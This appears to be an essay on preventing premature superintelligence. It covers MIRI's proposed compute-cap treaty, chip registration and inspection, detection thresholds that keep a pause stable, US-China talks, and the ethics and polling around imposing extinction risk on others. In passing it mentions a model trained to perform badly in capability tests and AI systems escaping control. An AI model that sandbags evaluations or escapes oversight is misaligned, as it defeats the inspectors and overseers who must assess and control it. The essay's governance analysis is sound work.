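Only a joint limit covering everyone able to build superintelligence could cap the total risk. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a general prohibition but leaves the details open. An agreement would have to forbid some earlier step that each side can observe, because by the time inspectors found a superintelligence it might be too late.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such an agreement in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit computing power by banning any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. It would also monitor runs above 10²². People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe.

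The limit is strict. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The draft would therefore ban new training runs a twentieth of that size. MIRI's researchers would rather ban harmless systems than let through a dangerous one, and they don't know how much computing power superintelligence would need.

A limit on computing power also weakens as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what would have taken 64 times as many at the start. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence. Such research is much harder to police than a data centre, because a few researchers with laptops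 could make progress on an algorithm without leaving a trace an inspector could see.

The alternative to limiting computing power is to limit what a system can do. Capabilities are a more direct measure of the danger, and a capability limit wouldn't ban large but harmless models. But each side would have to let the other test its best systems, and a developer could hide its strongest one or train it to perform badly in tests. Computing power is a cruder measure but harder to conceal.

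### Checking the chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than most software because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and require their owners to register them. MIRI's draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

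A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its theoretical speed, which is typical for a large training run, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A cheater who stayed just below the registration limit would therefore gain little from one cluster. They could try to connect many small clusters, so the draft also counts chips linked by fast networks as a single cluster.

Inspectors must then find out what registered chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training and show it to the inspectors, who would rerun parts of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

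Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country used 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had taken part. The sampling works only if the saved fingerprints are genuine, so both sides would have to trust the hardware, and that trust is scarce. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

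Random checks also miss unregistered chips, which a country might have bought before the agreement or smuggled in. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a large hidden site, because 100,000 H100s and their cooling use about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. A site with 10,000 chips would use about 14 megawatts, which a factory could disguise. Such a site would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about ten months. Spies and whistleblowers might be the only way to find it, so the draft's success would depend partly on people willing to report their own governments.

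### What a cheat would gain

An agreement does not need perfect inspections to hold. In the earlier example of two equal states, where catastrophe is worth −C and a safe win 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. If C is 1, a state that races while its rival pauses can expect 0.70, and if both race, each can expect 0.275. Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and that the other side then races too. Cheating is worth:

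0.70 − 0.425d

This is below 0.5 if d is above 47%. Without inspections, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but inspectors who caught just over 47% of violations would make the pause stable. They would need to catch only 12% if C were 2, but 82% if C were 0.

Inspectors must also catch violations early. Suppose they detect them so late that the cheat still has a 70% chance of winning the race that follows. With C at 1, they would have to catch 78% of violations. With C at 0, even certain detection would not be enough, and the agreement would need a further penalty. One argument for a low limit such as MIRI's is that a cheat would have further to go to reach a dangerous level of AI, which would give inspectors longer to find him.

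However, anyone who cheated could start with models that companies have already trained and improve them using a fraction of the original computation. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for additional training. Under the draft, members could also cut off the supply of chips to countries that never join and, if those countries still tried to build superintelligence, disable their projects by force. That would bring back the danger of war that accompanies any threat of sabotage, although a coalition of the two strongest AI powers would face less resistance from these countries than either power would face from the other.

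The leader and its rival may also disagree about when to stop. A freeze would preserve an American lead, so China might ask for time to catch up or for more chips. The United States might refuse, since China could use either to break out of the agreement later. The closer the two countries' capabilities are when they negotiate, the less each has to give up.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

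The two governments have begun to talk, but neither has publicly proposed such a limit. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. In November the two leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

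The November agreement has a precedent from two years earlier, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such commitments lower the chance that a machine starts a war by mistake. They don't limit how capable AI may become or how quickly companies train it. Neither side can easily check whether the other's officers make decisions themselves or merely approve what a computer recommends.

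The incident channel may be more useful for a future limit. If an AI system escaped control in one country and the government reported it, the other would learn something about its own risk and might value a pause more. Officials would also practice deciding which events matter and how much to reveal. But a government has reason not to report an accident that exposes a weakness or shows how far its research has advanced.

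The Cold War gives some reason to think that rivals can agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the Americans insisted on more inspections on Soviet territory than the two or three a year the Soviets would allow. An AI agreement might likewise start with the largest data centres and leave out the smaller sites and the research that neither side would let the other inspect.

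## Who may accept the risk for others

An agreement between the United States and China could limit the risk of catastrophe, but a tiny minority of people in two governments would still be choosing that limit for everyone else. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the two countries. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks of AI, but considered developers and governing bodies most responsible for addressing them.

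### Why a good average may not be enough

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of catastrophe a benevolent social planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. Such a planner adds up everyone's gains and losses, so the total can be positive even if one group loses a great deal.

Suppose the United States is certain to win if it races, but racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, while restraint gives each country an even chance of winning safely. Catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone, and the other values in the table are invented.

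| Citizen | Value of American victory | Value of Chinese victory | Prospects if the US races | Prospects if it holds back | Change from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| Chinese | 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.75 | −0.275 |
| Indian | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.60 | +0.065 |

If everyone outside the two countries shared the Indian's values, and the scale meant the same thing for each person, racing would raise the world's average by about 0.01 while making 1.4 billion Chinese people considerably worse off.

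People might object to a risk imposed without their consent even if it improves their prospects. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much the operation would raise her life expectancy. The Indian in the table has slightly better prospects if the United States races, but nobody asked her whether she accepts the risk.

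### Consent, real and imagined

Actual consent is the simplest standard, and racing fails it for all three citizens. The American can vote, but no election has been about superintelligence alone, and she bears the risk even if her side loses. She may not even know that leading AI laboratories aim to build superintelligence, since 44% of Americans in a Public First poll did not. The Chinese citizen can't vote out her own government, let alone the American one. The Indian can vote, but her government has no control over American laboratories.

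Continuing to live under a government does not amount to accepting its decision to risk developing superintelligence, because nobody can leave the area that a superintelligence would endanger. David Hume answered a similar argument about consent in 1748. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying there, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

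Compensation is another possible substitute for consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered letting people impose some risks on others if they compensate anyone they harm. But extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that people imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. A rational person would then choose the policy with the highest average value. With the values in the table, she would let the United States race at any risk below about 7%. People who know which country they live in would set limits ranging from zero for the Chinese citizen to 25% for the American.

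This method treats the three citizens impartially, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. It may show that a policy is fair, but not that anyone has authorized it. The method also assumes a willingness to gamble that many people may not have.

### A fair share of the benefit

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. He thinks this right can be overridden, since otherwise nobody could drive, but only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to travel.

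The American may meet this condition if ordinary people share the gains and the winner does not become a tyrant at home. The Indian bears the same 5% risk for a third of the American's gain, which is hard to call fair. The Chinese citizen bears that risk for a project meant to leave her country weaker. If China raced too, the two countries would endanger each other as drivers do, but both might end up worse off than if neither had raced.

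Hansson's condition also suggests that a state could improve its case by making binding promises to other countries. If the United States committed to sharing cures and leaving other countries independent, an American victory might be worth 0.8 to the Chinese citizen. Racing would still leave her worse off than restraint, but by 0.14 instead of 0.275. However, she would have to believe the promise, and a state with a decisive advantage could break it.

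### What someone could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a policy is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it, a view called contractualism. An objection is reasonable if it is stronger than the objections other people would have to the alternative. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one at a time, so a small benefit to billions of people cannot outweigh a severe harm to one.

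By this test, the Chinese citizen can reject racing, because she would lose 0.275 from it, while the American would lose only 0.20 from restraint. With these values, her objection is stronger at any risk of catastrophe above zero. The Indian citizen's interest in racing is too small to affect the result.

But considering a different third country can reverse this result. Suppose a Taiwanese citizen values an American victory at 0.9 and a Chinese victory at 0.1. Restraint reduces her prospects from 0.855 to 0.5, a loss of 0.355, so her objection to restraint is stronger than the Chinese citizen's objection to racing. Contractualism therefore does not automatically favour restraint, and applying it requires finding the person with the most to lose from each policy.

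These comparisons discount each harm by its probability, which Scanlon originally resisted. If harms count in full however unlikely, a person killed by a runaway superintelligence has a stronger complaint than one who survives under Chinese rule, and racing is wrong even at a risk of one in a billion. If the Chinese project might also escape control, people could die under either policy and the comparison is a tie. Johann Frick, who defends discounting, points out that counting harms in full could also forbid a vaccine that improves every child's prospects but will almost certainly kill one child in a million.

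### The case for imposing the risk anyway

Governments already expose foreigners to great danger without their consent. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, most of them in countries outside the war. If the United States may keep its nuclear weapons without Brazil's consent, perhaps it may also build superintelligence without Brazil's consent.

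Many governments deny that a state may endanger foreigners with nuclear weapons to protect itself, and in 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty to ban the weapons. In 1996, the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether using them would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. Defenders of deterrence claim that it protects foreigners too, by preventing war. An advocate of racing to build superintelligence can make a similar claim only if an American project would make the whole world safer than restraint would.

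No government can get everyone's consent, and requiring it would block even ordinary projects such as roads. That is a good reason to use a less demanding standard, but it does not justify ignoring people who have no vote. Within a country, elections, courts and shared benefits partly take the place of unanimous agreement, but foreigners have none of these protections.

The most persuasive objection is that restraint also puts other people at risk. A Taiwanese citizen, for example, did not choose to depend on American caution. One reply is that a state that races creates a new danger, while one that holds back fails to stop a danger its rival creates. Many philosophers think harming someone needs a stronger justification than failing to protect her.

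That distinction helps a government less when it has promised protection. The United States owes protection to its own citizens and has a treaty obligation to defend Japan, so it can't treat a rival's domination of either as merely the rival's wrongdoing. These duties give it a reason to take risks on behalf of Americans and Japanese, but they don't explain why Indians, to whom it has made no such promise, should share those risks.

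### What the public says it would accept

The best-known poll, from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The often-quoted 64% combines two answers, neither of which mentions a rival. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.

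The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and its president, Max Tegmark, overstated the survey result. He said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the institute reports only that 5% support the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% could include people who want strict regulation and still want America to win the race.

Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64%, but that poll, from May 2023, asked a different question and found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a more useful Reuters/Ipsos poll, which surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026. Asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying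 ahead of the rest of the world. In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad.

Mentioning China increases support for developing AI quickly, but usually not enough to change the majority view. America's New Majority Project, a polling project associated with the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked voters the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority chose stricter rules even if that might give China the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* by Swartz, the firm's head of product.

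Americans do value leading in AI when pollsters ask about it separately. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that they care strongly about keeping a competitive edge over China. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans consider it important for the country to be the leader in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

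But losing the lead is much milder than coming under a rival's control. A voter who would give up the lead for stricter rules might answer differently if she expected China to dominate her country afterwards. None of these questions covers the choice between a chance of extinction and a chance of foreign rule.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which half would reject even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. A majority would support even a 50-year delay to advanced AI, and four in five would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, or 4.5 percentage points. If only people alive today counted and superintelligence would stop them dying, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 8 points to be justified. Respondents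 may support the delay anyway because they care about future generations, dislike gambling with everyone's lives, or doubt that AI would keep them alive.

Evidence from the rival's citizens is thinner. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. But people can support regulation at home and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

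Even if most people in a poll accept a risk, those who answer no have not consented to it. Polls are more useful as evidence against a government's claim to speak for its people. An American president who accepted a 10% risk of catastrophe could hardly claim public support when Americans put safety ahead of leadership in AI by three to one.

### What a legitimate procedure would require

Draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 set out how a state should authorize an activity that endangers its neighbours. The state must assess the risk and approve the activity in advance, notify countries likely to suffer harm, and consult them. If the countries cannot agree, the state may go ahead but must take the others' interests into account. The articles are not a binding treaty, and the commission had dangers such as pollution in mind, but the same steps would suit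 superintelligence.

A government would first have to disclose its estimates. It should give the chances of catastrophe and of rival control, both if it races and if it holds back, and report where its advisers disagree. Companies rarely disclose that much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 7% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended that it state the maximum risk it would accept in terms of probability and severity. Secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out such figures, since a rival would learn little about how to build a system from an estimate that the system has a 10% chance of escaping control.

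People with no stake in the project should then check the estimates. Adrian Kent recommended this for collider experiments. He also wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone assessed a particular machine. The think tank CFG found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries. An agency for superintelligence would need access to the most advanced systems and the freedom to publish conclusions that the developer or the president disliked. Gallup reports that majorities of Americans favour independent expert testing.

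A legislature should make the decision itself, because it represents the losing side of an election as well as the winning one and has to argue in public. During the Manhattan Project, Congress provided about $2 billion, but only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for, and Congress never voted on the risk that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. For superintelligence, lawmakers could approve a stated amount of extra risk for one year at a time, so they would have to vote again as the evidence changed. If they voted before a system was ready, the country would lose little of its lead.

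Voters can refuse a dangerous technology even at a late stage. In a 1978 referendum, about 50.5% of Austrian voters opposed starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Their decision was easier than a vote on superintelligence would be, because no rival was going to dominate Austria if it left the reactor off.

A vote in China would carry less weight, because the National People's Congress has never rejected a bill that the leadership put before it. Its approval would be poor evidence that Chinese citizens accepted the risk. And the US Congress could not consent for Indians or Brazilians.

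If other states had a veto, any of them, including an ally of the rival, could block a project. Consultation is more realistic, and governments sometimes respond to outside pressure. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over nuclear tests in the Pacific. France refused to take part in the case, but in 1974 it announced it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

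Some countries have leverage over the states developing superintelligence. The Netherlands could make its exports of chip-making machines depend on how the buyer limits risk, and Taiwan could do the same with its chips, although both rely on American protection. Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. They could ask the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025 to examine the leading states' risk estimates, but the panel has no power to stop a project.
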